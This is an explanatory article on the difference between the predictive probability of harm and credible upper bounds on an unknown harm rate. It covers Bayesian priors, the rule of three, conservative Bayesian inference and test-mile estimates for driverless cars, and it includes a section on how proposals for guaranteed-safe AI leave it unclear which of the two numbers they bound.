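# Predictive Harm Probabilities and Credible Upper Bounds on an Unknown Harm Rate

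## Two ways to state an uncertain risk of harm

The predictive harm probability and the credible upper bound are two ways to summarise how dangerous a system is when its exact rate of harm is unknown. The system might be a drug, a pump in a power station, a self-driving car or a chatbot. Engineers who have some evidence from testing can report the predictive harm probability, which is the probability that the next use does harm, averaged over every rate that is still possible. Or they can report a credible upper bound, which is a ceiling on the rate that holds with a stated probability, for instance a 95% probability that no more than one use in a thousand does harm. Both are numbers between 0 and 1 that come from the same probability distribution, and people may call either one "the risk". But the two can differ greatly, and either can be the larger.

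### Terms and symbols

An exposure is one occasion on which harm could happen, such as one use of a product, one mile of driving, or one year of running a plant. The harm rate, θ, is the long-run share of exposures that end in harm under the same conditions. A product with θ = 0.003 causes harm in about 3 of every 1,000 uses on average. Testers observe only a finite number of exposures, so they have to infer θ from those.

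A Bayesian assessor describes what they know about θ with a probability distribution. The prior, p(θ), is that distribution before the evidence comes in. The posterior, p(θ | E), is the distribution once the assessor has taken the evidence E into account. Bayes' theorem connects them:

p(θ | E) = p(θ) × p(E | θ) / p(E)

The term p(E | θ), called the likelihood, is the probability of getting the evidence E if the rate were θ, and p(E) is a constant that makes the posterior sum to one. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, illustrate the theorem with turbine trips at a power plant. The prior includes general knowledge of the turbine's design and the records of similar plants. The likelihood is based on the plant's own record, which is the number of trips over a given number of years. They define the plant's true rate as its average trip rate in a thought experiment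 in which it runs for millions of years.

The predictive probability is the probability that the next exposure causes harm, and it equals the mean of the posterior:

P(harm at the next exposure | E) = ∫ θ p(θ | E) dθ

An assessor who thinks θ is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.003 has a predictive probability of 0.002, even though they are certain that θ is not 0.002.

The credible upper bound, u, is the smallest value that θ stays at or below with posterior probability of at least q:

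u = the smallest value for which P(θ ≤ u | E) ≥ q

The assessor chooses the credible level q, often 95%. For the assessor with even odds on two rates, the 95% bound is 0.003 and the 50% bound is 0.001. The words "smallest" and "at least" in the definition matter whenever the posterior puts positive probability on individual rates.

### Chance and ignorance in three systems

Risk analysts usually sort uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatory uncertainty is what the model treats as chance, and it would remain even if θ were known. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about θ itself, which more evidence could reduce. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026), a review, gives the usual account that further data may improve an analyst's estimate of how outcomes vary but will not reduce the variation itself.

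Three imaginary systems show what the division does to the two numbers.

Each use of system A carries a known, independent 1% chance of harm. System B harms the same 1% of its users every time they use it and never harms the others, as a food containing a rare allergen might, and nobody can tell in advance which users it will harm. System C is probably harmless, but there is a 1% chance that it has a hidden defect that causes harm on every use.

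The predictive probability that a randomly chosen user's next use causes harm is 1% for all three systems. For A, it is 1% by definition. For B, it is the chance of picking one of the vulnerable users. For C, it is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.

The bounds differ. In system A the rate is 0.01 for certain, so the bound is 0.01 at every level. The same holds for system B if vulnerable people use it about as often as everyone else, since 1% of all uses then end in harm. In system C the rate θ is either 0 or 1. The probability that θ is 0 is 99%, which exceeds 95%, so the 95% bound is 0. The 99.5% bound is 1, because 99% is less than 99.5% and no value between 0 and 1 adds any probability.

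| System | Harm rate θ | Next random use | 95% bound | 99.5% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: independent chance on every use | 1%, known | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| B: a fixed share of users | 1%, known | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| C: possible hidden defect | 0 or 100% | 1% | 0 | 100% |

Reporting only the 95% bound for system C omits the system's only danger, even though the arithmetic is correct. The 99.5% bound is 100%, which is misleading on its own because the system is almost certainly harmless. The predictive probability avoids both problems, but it doesn't show that C's harms would all occur together.

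The systems also differ in what an assessor learns from a single harmless use. With A, the assessor learns nothing new, because the harm rate was already known. With B, the assessor learns that one user will never be harmed, but nothing about the others. With C, the harmless use rules out the defect, and both numbers drop to zero. In practice, calling C's uncertainty epistemic means that one simple trial removes it.

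### Where chance ends and ignorance begins

The US National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) presents chance and ignorance as two distinct types of uncertainty. Much of the engineering literature expresses more doubt that the world itself is divided this way. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller foresees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory otherwise. The label can therefore change even if the machine does not. For example, System A's 1% might come from the temperature of a part that nobody has thought to measure. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) makes the same point about language models. It argues that the distinction is unambiguous only within a given model, and that a source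 of uncertainty can be aleatory in one model and epistemic in another. In *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, Fauriat (2026) treats the boundary as a decision about where to stop refining.

The choice of what counts as an exposure hardly affects the predictive probability, but it can greatly change the bound. Suppose one in every hundred devices a factory makes is flawed, and a flawed device harms its owner on every use. One analyst treats an exposure as the use of a device drawn from the production line. Harm then happens on 1% of exposures, the analyst knows this rate, and the bound is 1% at any credibility level. Another analyst treats an exposure as a use of the particular device a customer has bought. Its rate is either 0 or 1, so the 95% bound is zero and the 99.5% bound is 100%. The analysts agree on every fact about the factory and agree that the customer's first use carries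 a 1% risk. Their bounds differ only because the first analyst treats the draw of the device as chance and the second treats it as ignorance.

The general reason is short. Let z stand for whatever detail the finer model adds, here whether the device has the flaw. Then

P(harm) = Σ P(harm | z) × P(z)

and this sum comes out the same wherever the analyst files z. In the coarse model θ is the whole sum, a single number. In the finer model θ is P(harm | z), which changes with z and so has a spread. Moving uncertainty across the line preserves the mean and can change every percentile.

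Earthquake engineers estimate how often the shaking at a site will exceed a given strength. They draw a mean hazard curve along with "fractile" curves, which are percentiles of the uncertain rate and so amount to credible bounds. *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a chapter of the National Academies' 1997 review of guidance in the field, compares two ways of modelling a site in the eastern United States. One assumes that earthquakes strike at random across a zone, and the other assumes an uncertain number of faults, each with an uncertain location, orientation and state of stress. Since little is known about those faults, the mean hazard is about the same in both models. But the fault-based model has far more epistemic uncertainty, its fractile curves look very different, and even the median changes. The panel concluded that a decision based on the fractiles depends on an "essentially arbitrary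 choice" of how much epistemic uncertainty to put in the model.

*The Role of Epistemic Uncertainty Estimations in Seismic Safety Decision Making* (Liou and Abrahamson, 2024) describes the same pattern, in which simpler models have more aleatory and less epistemic uncertainty, and the mean hazard does not depend on the split. It also gives a warning that seems to me more worrying for anyone who relies on bounds.

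For heavily simplified models, the true hazard generally lies outside the epistemic range, although analysts commonly assume it lies inside. In the factory example, the production-line analyst's bound is 1% at every level, while the customer's own device has a rate of either 0 or 100%.

The distinction may not be worth making for a single event. *The use of multiple models within an organisation* (2020) notes that someone who cares about one toss of a possibly biased coin faces a single combined uncertainty. The National Academies' seismic panel gives a similar example, in which the uncertainty about a coin is all aleatory before the toss and epistemic once the coin has landed under somebody's hand, but a rational person would accept the same bets at both times.

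A bound on θ can still be useful, but it is incomplete until the assessor has said what counts as an exposure and what stays fixed from one exposure to the next. Liou and Abrahamson similarly say that hazard studies should clearly define their level of simplification. System B shows how easily the specification can change. Its rate across all users is 1%, but a user who asks about their own rate faces the same uncertainty as system C's assessor. That rate is either 0 or 100%, and the 95% bound on it is zero.

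### Probability of frequency

The standard framework for using both numbers together comes from Kaplan and Garrick. They thought the two-hundred-year dispute over the meaning of probability arose largely because people used one word in two senses. They used "frequency" for the outcome of an experiment with repeated trials, real or imagined, and "probability" for a numerical measure of someone's state of knowledge.

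The scale for the second idea comes from an imagined basket of coupons numbered from 1 to 1,000. A person about to draw one blindfolded has a certain degree of confidence that its number will be 632 or lower, and "probability 0.632" means that degree of confidence. People can also use this scale for events that happen only once, such as tomorrow's horse race.

They then ask for the probability of heads on the next toss of a coin, and for the share of heads if someone tosses it 10,000 times. The first answer is one number, but the share is uncertain, so the second answer is a curve showing how probable each possible share is. They call this a "probability of frequency". Their frequency φ corresponds to θ here, and their curve p(φ) is the prior or posterior.

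The curve yields the next-toss probability in two steps. Suppose first that the frequency were known to be φ. The probability of heads on the next toss would then be φ as well. *It's all in your head* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning arguments, traces this step to the statistician Bruno de Finetti: a person who knows only the chance of an outcome, and who regards the repeats as exchangeable (their order makes no difference), must use that chance as their own probability for the next repeat. Since the frequency is in fact unknown, the assessor weights each φ by its probability and adds up:

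P(heads on the next toss) = ∫ φ p(φ) dφ

This is the mean of the curve, and it is the predictive probability.

The mean does not determine the posterior, because many posteriors have the same mean. For example, the mean is 0.01 for system A, which has all its probability on θ = 0.01; for system C, which has 99% on θ = 0 and 1% on θ = 1; and for a posterior spread evenly between 0 and 0.02. Their 95% upper bounds are 0.01, 0 and 0.019 respectively, so someone who has only the mean cannot tell which bound applies. A single bound does not determine the posterior either, but the bounds at every level together do.

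Kaplan and Garrick wanted the curve for a practical reason. Whenever analysts presented a risk estimate, someone would ask how confident they were in it. The question seemed to make no sense if the estimate already expressed a degree of confidence, yet it clearly had some merit. A distribution over frequencies let the analysts answer it. Kaplan and Garrick's full definition of risk is therefore a list of scenarios, each with its damage and a probability curve for its frequency. They accept that a decision-maker can reduce this to a single number, but warn that doing so loses a great deal of information.

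Both numbers depend on the observer as well as on the system. Kaplan and Garrick recall a case in Los Angeles in which some people put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. The man would have said there was no risk in reaching in, but anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed. Kaplan and Garrick also claim that two rational people with identical evidence must arrive at the same risk curves. Many Bayesians would not accept this, because two people can start from different priors.

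The framework also needs an extension for cases like system B, where the rate differs from one user to another. Kaplan and Garrick sketch one for power plants, in which the analyst first estimates how the rate varies across the population of plants, then uses that variation as the prior for a particular plant. A 1993 conference paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Is probability of frequency too narrow?*, extends the vocabulary to frequency of frequency, frequency of probability and probability of probability.

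### The objection that harm rates are fictional

In *A predictive Bayesian approach to risk analysis in health care*, Aven and Eidesen (2007) deny that θ is a real quantity about which one can be uncertain, and they criticize Kaplan and Garrick by name for treating it as one. They argue that the failure rate of a surgical operation is a share of an infinite population of similar operations, and that no such population exists. It is also unclear whether "similar" covers other hospitals, other countries or other procedures. In their view, an analyst who introduces such a parameter and then worries about its value has created an uncertainty that the operation itself does not have. A full analysis may need hundreds of these parameters and produce intervals too wide to support any conclusion.

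They propose that analysts predict things that people can eventually observe. In their example, a patient must choose between an established treatment and a promising new one, and the analyst predicts outcomes for the next 100 patients at the hospital. For the established treatment, the analyst predicts 90 successes, with a 90% interval from 85 to 95, and gives the patient a 0.90 probability of success. For the new treatment, the analyst predicts 95 successes, with an interval from 70 to 99, and gives the patient a 0.97 probability of success.

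The example counts against the objection, because each treatment still gets both a probability for the next case and a range for the share over many cases. The new treatment's range is also too wide for chance alone to explain. If the established treatment had a success rate of exactly 90%, more than nine in ten batches of 100 patients would have between 85 and 95 successes, so its reported interval requires hardly any uncertainty about the rate. But a known rate of 95% for the new treatment would nearly always give between 91 and 99 successes. An interval that reaches down to 70 makes sense only if the analyst is unsure how good the new treatment is, which is uncertainty about θ even if the analyst never writes the symbol.

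Aven and Eidesen nearly agree with this. They accept that two equal probabilities can rest on very different amounts of background information, and they say the difference will often show when the analyst considers several similar events instead of one.

De Finetti's representation theorem makes the reply general. Suppose an assessor regards a series of exposures as exchangeable, however long it runs. Then their probability for any particular sequence of n exposures with k harms must have the form

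∫ θᵏ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ p(θ) dθ

for some distribution p(θ). An assessor who never mentions a rate, and who bets only on things that people can observe, therefore bets exactly as if there were an unknown rate with a distribution over it. De Finetti himself held that probability does not exist as a feature of the world, so nobody has to believe in θ as a physical fact in order to use it. A bound on θ is then shorthand for a bound on the share of harmful exposures in a very large batch.

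The National Academies' seismic panel pointed out that the theorem provides a way to combine the two kinds of uncertainty, but not a way to separate them in practice or to make decisions once they are separate. Analysts must also still answer the question about "similar" operations to judge whether exposures are exchangeable. When exposures don't form a natural series, as with a machine that runs once or a product that changes every week, a bound on the long-run rate means little, but the predictive probability for the next use still makes sense.

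### Two misreadings of a 95% bound

Neither the arithmetic nor ordinary phrasing reveals when an analyst has mixed up the two numbers. *Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem* (2017) defines an aleatory probability as the share of an infinite number of equivalent trials in which an event occurs, and an epistemic probability as a representation of imperfect knowledge, and observes that the mathematics of the two is identical. *On the Role of Decision Theory in Uncertainty Analysis* (2010) shows that analysts use the same words, the probability that a future observation equals 1, both for the true chance of a natural event and for what they would bet when they do not know that chance.

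The chance that a system's next use does harm can be much smaller or much larger than a 95% upper bound on its harm rate. Suppose a report gives a bound of 0.001. If the assessor gives 90% probability to a rate of zero and 10% to a rate of 0.001, the chance of harm on the next use is 0.0001. If the assessor instead gives 96% to a rate of 0.001 and 4% to a rate of 0.5, the bound is the same, but the chance of harm is about 0.021, roughly twenty times the bound.

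It is also a mistake to infer a 5% chance of harm from the assessor being 95% sure that the system is safe. The remaining 5% is the maximum probability that the harm rate exceeds 0.001, and a rate above 0.001 can still be low. If the assessor gives 95% probability to a rate of 0.001 and 5% to a rate of 0.002, the chance of harm is 0.00105, or about one in a thousand. The chance of harm is close to 5% only when a rate above the bound makes harm nearly certain, as in system C.

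As Kaplan and Garrick correctly explain, a 90th-percentile curve means that the analyst is 90% confident that damage of a given size or worse occurs no more often than the curve indicates. Similarly, the report's 95% bound means that, given the evidence, the prior and the model, the probability that the long-run share of harmful exposures is 0.001 or less is at least 95%.

### Why the question arises for AI

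Some proposals for making AI safe promise a bound on harm without specifying whether it applies to the predictive probability of harm or is a credible upper bound on the harm rate. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a family of designs with three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions lead to outcomes, and it may be a distribution over several theories, each a complete hypothesis about the world. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier checks the system against the specification, relative to the world model, and produces a proof or some other quantitative guarantee, such as an upper bound on the probability of a violation. Suppose a world model gives 99% to theories on which an action is harmless and 1% to a theory on which it is certain to do harm. A verifier that averages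 over the theories can certify a violation probability of at most 1%, while one that uses a 95% credible bound can certify a rate of zero. The paper uses language that fits both kinds of claim. It describes one of its strongest grades of verifier as bounding the "true probability" of failure, and it infers from a million safe miles that a car's failure rate is "probably" below one in a million, without giving a credible level. It also allows world models that contain a whole set of distributions, for which there may be no single average to report. Later work has not removed the ambiguity. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) computes upper bounds on the probability that an agent breaks a security policy, whatever the correlations between the uncertain conditions in the policy. These are bounds on a probability that the method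 cannot determine exactly, which is different from a percentile of an unknown rate. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) proposes a guardrail that relies on a predicted probability of harm and blocks an action when that estimate is too high.

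## Computing both numbers from test results

An assessor first defines what counts as an exposure and as harm, then chooses a likelihood and a prior, and uses the test results to compute the posterior distribution of the harm rate. The posterior's mean is the predictive probability of harm, and its 95th percentile is the 95% upper bound.

The arithmetic is mostly easy, but choosing the prior is harder, and the choice matters most when testing has found no harm.

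### From prior to posterior

Suppose testers use a product n times, under the conditions in which customers will use it, and k of those uses cause harm. If every use causes harm with the same probability θ, independently of the others, the likelihood is θᵏ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, the probability of a particular sequence with k harmful uses.

The usual prior to pair with it is a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), whose density is proportional to θᵃ⁻¹ (1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹. The positive numbers a and b set its shape, and its mean is a / (a + b). Beta(1, 1) is flat, so statisticians call it the uniform prior. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives

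θᵃ⁻¹ (1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹ × θᵏ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = θᵃ⁺ᵏ⁻¹ (1 − θ)ᵇ⁺ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻¹

This has the same form as the prior, so the posterior is Beta(a + k, b + n − k). The assessor just adds the harms to a and the harmless uses to b. As Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) explain in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, a Beta(a, b) prior is equivalent to having already seen a harms in a + b exposures. The predictive probability is

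(a + k) / (a + b + n)

Finding the bound generally requires a computer, though any spreadsheet can do it. It can be found by hand when the prior is uniform and no harms occur in n tests. The posterior probability that θ is at most u is then 1 − (1 − u)ⁿ⁺¹, and setting this to 0.95 gives u = 1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1)).

After 10,000 harmless uses, the posterior is Beta(1, 10,001), the predictive probability is 1/10,002, or about 0.0001, and the 95% bound is about 0.0003. If one of the 10,000 uses had done harm, the posterior would be Beta(2, 10,000), with a predictive probability of 0.0002 and a bound of 0.00047.

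The choice of number therefore affects how long testing takes. Suppose a safety rule requires a risk below one in ten thousand. Testers need 9,999 harmless uses if the rule refers to the predictive probability, and 29,955 if it refers to the 95% bound. A single harm during testing raises these totals to about 20,000 and 47,400. If the rule doesn't specify which number it refers to, the amount of testing required is uncertain by a factor of two or three.

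### The rules of succession and of three

With a uniform prior and k harmful uses out of n, the predictive probability of harm is (k + 1) / (n + 2), known as Laplace's rule of succession. The rule is equivalent to adding one imaginary harmful use and one imaginary harmless use to the record. It never gives a risk of zero, whereas the raw share k/n does so after a single harmless use, which is too little evidence for that conclusion.

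The rule of three is a shortcut for computing the bound. After n uses without harm, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n. Cook (2010) derives this briefly in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*. The limit is the rate p at which n uses without harm would have only a 5% chance, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms of both sides gives n log(1 − p) = log 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, log(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n.

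That derivation uses no prior, and the result is a classical confidence bound. If the rate were above 3/n, the tests would have produced at least one harm with a probability of at least 95%. The bound doesn't give the probability that the rate is below 3/n. With a uniform prior, the credible bound is about 3/(n + 1), almost the same, so an assessor who accepts that prior can treat 3/n as an approximate 95% credible bound on θ. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, compared the common "noninformative" priors, which statisticians design to add as little information as possible. They found that only the uniform prior and Zellner's prior agree with the rule.

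Tuyl and colleagues also correct a popular extension of the rule, which treats 3 as a 95% limit on the number of harms in the next n uses. The rule limits the average number of harms, and the actual number varies around that average. With a uniform prior and a large n, the probability of exactly j harms is close to (1/2)ʲ⁺¹. The probability of three or fewer harms is therefore about 94%, and the limit has to be four to exceed 95%. They suggest a "rule of four" for counts.

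### Rates per unit of time

A pump that runs continuously has no separate uses to count, so engineers count failures per hour. The likelihood is a Poisson distribution, and the matching prior is a gamma distribution, Gamma(a, b), with mean a/b. After x failures in t hours, the posterior is Gamma(a + x, b + t), with mean (a + x) / (b + t).

*Risk, Failure Probability, and Failure Rate* (Adams 2017), a short NASA note, gives formulas for estimating failures per use and per hour, using Jeffreys priors, a standard noninformative choice. The estimate is (k + 0.5) / (n + 1) per use after k failures in n uses, and (x + 0.5) / t per hour after x failures in t hours. For a pump with no failures in 10,000 hours, the second formula gives 0.00005 failures per hour. Both formulas give only the posterior mean, so an engineer has to compute the 95% upper bound separately from the same posterior. For this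 pump, the bound is 0.00019 failures per hour.

The mean of a gamma posterior is the expected number of failures per hour. The probability of at least one failure in the next hour is lower, because an hour could contain more than one failure, but the difference is negligible when failures are rare.

### What the prior contributes

The table below shows how three priors change the results of the same 10,000 uses. All figures are per million uses.

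| Prior | Mean, no harms | 95% bound, no harms | Mean, one harm | 95% bound, one harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 100 | 300 | 200 | 470 |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50 | 190 | 150 | 390 |
| Beta(0.01, 1) | 1.0 | 0.34 | 100 | 300 |

After n tests with no observed harm, the mean is roughly a/n. The value of a comes entirely from the prior, which is why the three means differ by a factor of a hundred. After one observed harm, they are within a factor of two of each other.

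The last prior also gives a predictive probability of one in a million, about three times its 95% bound, although the bound is usually the larger of the two. About 96% of this posterior lies below its mean. The mean depends mostly on the remaining few per cent, which includes far higher rates. The 99% bound is more than 25 in a million.

Each prior describes a belief about the product before any testing. The uniform and Jeffreys priors both give a 50% probability that the product harms people on more than half of all uses. Winkler and colleagues point out that hardly anyone believes this about a new medical product. Beta(0.01, 1) gives a 50% probability that the rate is below 10⁻³⁰ and about a 2% probability that it is above one in ten. That might suit someone who thinks a product is either incapable of harm or badly flawed, as with system C. It would be reckless as a default, because it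 makes a clean record look far more reassuring than most assessors could justify.

Winkler and colleagues recommend asking people what they actually believe. Their example is a new contrast agent for X-rays, which has caused no serious reactions in 167 patients, while the old agent caused them in about 15 of every 10,000. The rule of three gives a bound of 1.8% for the new agent, about twelve times the old agent's known risk. Suppose a doctor expects the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, and is 95% sure that it is less than five times as risky. A Beta(0.042, 27.96) prior fits those two judgements. After the 167 patients, the predictive probability is 0.022% and the 95% bound is 0.11%. The doctor would now favour the new agent on either number, whereas the bound from the rule of three would have been a reason for caution.

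They also describe a case in which a cautious-looking bound misleads. One of the authors had a newborn daughter who tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, in a screening programme that had produced about 13,000 correct negatives and no earlier positives. To work out the chance that she was ill, the family needed the test's false-positive rate. The rule of three puts that rate at no more than 0.00023, which gives about a 2% chance of illness. The posterior mean, from a prior based on expert advice, was 1 in 14,000, which gives about 5%. The upper bound made illness look less likely because it overstated the false-positive rate. The predictive probability was the right input because the question was whether one particular result was false.

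### Conservative Bayesian inference

Few assessors can defend an entire prior curve. An engineer might have good grounds for being 90% sure that a product's harm rate is at most one in 100,000, and have no view on how the probability is spread above or below that point. Drawing a beta curve through the one judgement adds beliefs that the engineer doesn't hold. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011 for safety-critical software, avoids this. It has four steps:

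1. The assessor writes down only the beliefs they can justify, such as a probability w that θ is at most ε.
2. They choose the claim that they want to support, such as "θ is at most p" or "the next use will be harmless".
3. They consider every prior that fits the stated beliefs. There are infinitely many, and each gives its own posterior probability for the claim.
4. They report the lowest of those probabilities.

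The fourth step is easier than it sounds, because the worst prior usually puts all its probability on a few values. Suppose the claim is that θ is at most p, where p is larger than ε, and the product has a clean record of n uses. The claim gets least support if the clean record was as unlikely as possible for a good product and as likely as possible for a bad one. So the worst prior puts probability w on ε, the highest rate in the good range, and the remaining 1 − w just above p, the lowest rate that would make the claim false. The posterior confidence in the claim is then

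w(1 − ε)ⁿ / [w(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − w)(1 − p)ⁿ]

For the engineer above, with 10,000 harmless uses, this reaches 95% when p is 0.000085. That is the conservative 95% bound.

The doubtful 10% raises the predictive probability most when placed at a different rate, about 0.000114, which gives a worst-case predictive probability of 0.000014. A rate barely above the target would add little harm. A rate of 1% would add a lot, but 10,000 harmless uses have all but ruled it out.

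Both results are well below the uniform prior's 0.0003 and 0.0001. The method is conservative only relative to its starting beliefs, and this engineer began with a very favourable one. The engineer has 90% confidence in a range to which the uniform prior assigns a probability of only 0.001%.

To report both numbers conservatively, an assessor has to find the worst-case prior for each one separately. If the engineer uses the prior that is worst for the predictive probability to check the claim that θ is at most 0.0003, the calculation returns 100% confidence, because both of that prior's values are below 0.0003. The worst-case confidence is actually 99.4%. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows that the same mistake is possible in the other direction, and that the error always makes the system look safer. *Conservative Software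 Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) also reports that the worst priors for predicting future demands differ from those for a credible bound.

### Test miles for driverless cars

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to the question of how far a fleet of autonomous vehicles must drive without a death to show that it is as safe as human drivers. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. Using classical statistics, a RAND Corporation study had calculated that showing that a fleet matches this rate with 95% confidence would take 275 million miles without a fatality. Waymo had driven just over 20 million miles on public roads when Zhao and colleagues wrote.

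Their assessor starts with some confidence that the car is already a hundred times safer than a human driver. With 90% prior confidence, the assessor needs 69 million fatality-free miles to be 95% sure that the car is at least as safe as a human, and with 10%, 476 million. The formula above reproduces both figures. It also shows that the conservative method requires fewer miles than RAND's when the prior confidence is above roughly 50%, and more when it is below.

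The 69 million figure depends heavily on the prior belief. A car exactly as dangerous as a human driver would complete that many miles without a death about 47% of the time, so the drive alone is weak evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the initial 90% confidence could come from simple backup systems that bring the car to a safe stop, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. They say more research is needed on whether such evidence could justify 90% confidence in a rate of about one death per 10 billion miles. If the assessor's only prior belief concerns the hundredfold target, no amount of driving can support a stricter claim.

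Deaths during testing greatly increase the number of miles the conservative method requires. After one death, an assessor with a uniform prior needs 1.15 billion miles to support a bound of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, while the conservative assessor with 90% prior confidence needs 3.88 billion. After 43 deaths, supporting a bound of 8.72 per billion takes 6.4 billion miles with the uniform prior and 78.9 billion with the conservative method.

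The study also covers software updates. Suppose the old version has driven the required 69 million miles. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. If they are 99% sure, it needs about 19 million fatality-free miles of its own, and if they are 80% sure, about 170 million. The last figure exceeds the original 69 million because the assessor now has only a belief about how the new version compares with the old one, rather than direct grounds for confidence in it.

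### Predicting the next demands

Engineers who assess a protection system, such as the software that shuts down a reactor, count "demands", the occasions when the software has to act. Salako and Muhammad work out the lowest posterior probability that the software will handle all the next m demands correctly. When m is 1, this is one minus the worst-case predictive probability of failure.

Their assessor divides the possible failure rates into intervals and gives each a probability. After a clean record, one rate is the most damaging, as in the engineer's example. The worst prior puts all of each interval's probability at the rate closest to that one, which is the upper end for intervals below it and the lower end for intervals above it. The interval that contains the most damaging rate has all its probability there.

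In one comparison, an assessor wants a 99% probability that the next 46 demands will succeed. With a uniform prior, 4,602 failure-free demands are enough. A conservative assessor who keeps only the uniform prior's probabilities that the failure rate is below one in a million and below one in 10,000 needs 46,861. Moving the second cut-off to one in 50,000 lowers the requirement to 39,294, and moving it to one in 100,000 lowers it to 40,440.

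| Failures seen | Demands needed, uniform prior | Demands needed, conservative |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 39,294 to 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 to 62,567 |
| 9 | 46,239 | 245,460 to 256,362 |

The tenfold gap in the first row arises even though both assessors assign the same probability to every interval. The uniform prior spreads nearly all its probability over high failure rates, which a short run without failures rules out. The conservative assessor has to allow for 99.99% of the probability sitting at one low but damaging rate, around 0.00024, which takes tens of thousands of demands to rule out. Much of the reassurance in the standard calculation therefore comes from the shape of the prior between the cut-offs, which is the part assessors find hardest to justify.

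If the assessor has divided the possible failure rates into only two intervals, a single failure reduces the worst-case probability of future success to zero, however many successes there have been. This happens because the assessor's stated beliefs allow all the probability in the lower interval to be at a rate of exactly zero, which the failure rules out, and the rest to be close to a rate of one. Salako and Muhammad defend this result because the assessor has offered nothing to exclude it. That is logically correct, but the result is useless for deciding about software that failed once in a million demands. They solve the problem by adding a third interval, which requires evidence that the software is very reliable but not perfect.

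Engineers who find a failure usually fix the fault and may want to restart the count from zero. Salako and Muhammad cite work by Littlewood and Wright showing that it is more conservative to keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume the repair changed nothing.

### When the log leaves out the type of failure

A test log may record that a system failed but not how. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study a monitor that decides whether to override a car's planned manoeuvre. The monitor can fail by intervening when there is no danger or by missing a real danger. Their assessor starts with 90% confidence that the total error rate is at most 1.09 in 10 billion, and wants 95% confidence in some upper bound.

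Not knowing the type of failure makes no difference if the monitor has never failed, but it matters a great deal after one failure. Suppose the assessor knows that the failure was a missed danger, and their prior beliefs allow a reliable monitor to be one that never misses a danger and only raises false alarms. The failure rules out that kind of monitor. In the worst case, it was the only kind of reliable monitor the assessor believed in, so their confidence falls to zero and no number of later successes can restore it. An assessor who knows only that some failure occurred instead calculates that a finite number of successes will restore their confidence.

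If the assessor can justify a tiny minimum rate for each type of failure, recovery becomes possible but slow. After about 900 billion correct decisions and one failure of known type, the monitor needs roughly 10 trillion more correct decisions to recover, about a thousand times as many as in the calculation without failure types. The assessor therefore gets a more optimistic answer from the less detailed log, even with a conservative method. For incomplete logs, Salako and Muhammad offer a safe alternative, which is to calculate the worst-case confidence for every possible split of the failures between the two types and use the lowest.

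### Tests that are not independent

The calculations so far assume that tests are independent at a given harm rate, but in practice they often aren't. If testers run a device 100 times in each of 100 settings, and the outcome within a setting is always the same, they have only 100 independent results. With a uniform prior and no harms, the predictive probability is then about 1% and the 95% bound about 3%. Both are about a hundred times higher than if all 10,000 tests were treated as independent. Safety tests that give a language model many similar prompts have the same problem.

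Testers may not know whether their results are correlated. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows for this uncertainty with a model that has two unknowns, the long-run failure rate x and the probability λ that one failure is followed by another. If λ equals x, the tests are independent and the probability of no failures in n tests is (1 − x)ⁿ. If λ is 1, every test repeats the result of the first, so the probability of no failures is 1 − x for any number of tests. Software that fails on one demand in 10,000 would then have a 99.99% chance of passing every test, however many were run.

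One of their examples gives a 5% prior probability to positive correlation between tests and computes the worst-case confidence that the failure rate is at most one in 10,000. As harmless tests accumulate, this confidence rises at first, just as it would with independent tests, then peaks and declines towards zero. Independent tests are unlikely to produce a very long run without failures at any failure rate above zero, but perfectly correlated tests can easily produce one, so the assessor's small initial doubt about independence eventually determines the result. Negative correlation, where failures tend to alternate with successes, has almost no effect on the result when there are no failures.

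The decline disappears if the software might contain no faults at all. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, also from 2022, Salako and Zhao show that the worst-case confidence in a bound b then levels off at

w / [w + (1 − b)φ]

where w is the prior probability that the software is free of faults and φ is the prior probability of positive correlation. For w = 70% and φ = 5%, the limit for any small b is about 93%, so this assessor can never reach a 95% bound by testing alone. To reach 99%, they would need φ to be below about 0.7%. An assessor who was certain of independence would have a 99% bound of 0.000037 after 100,000 harmless tests.

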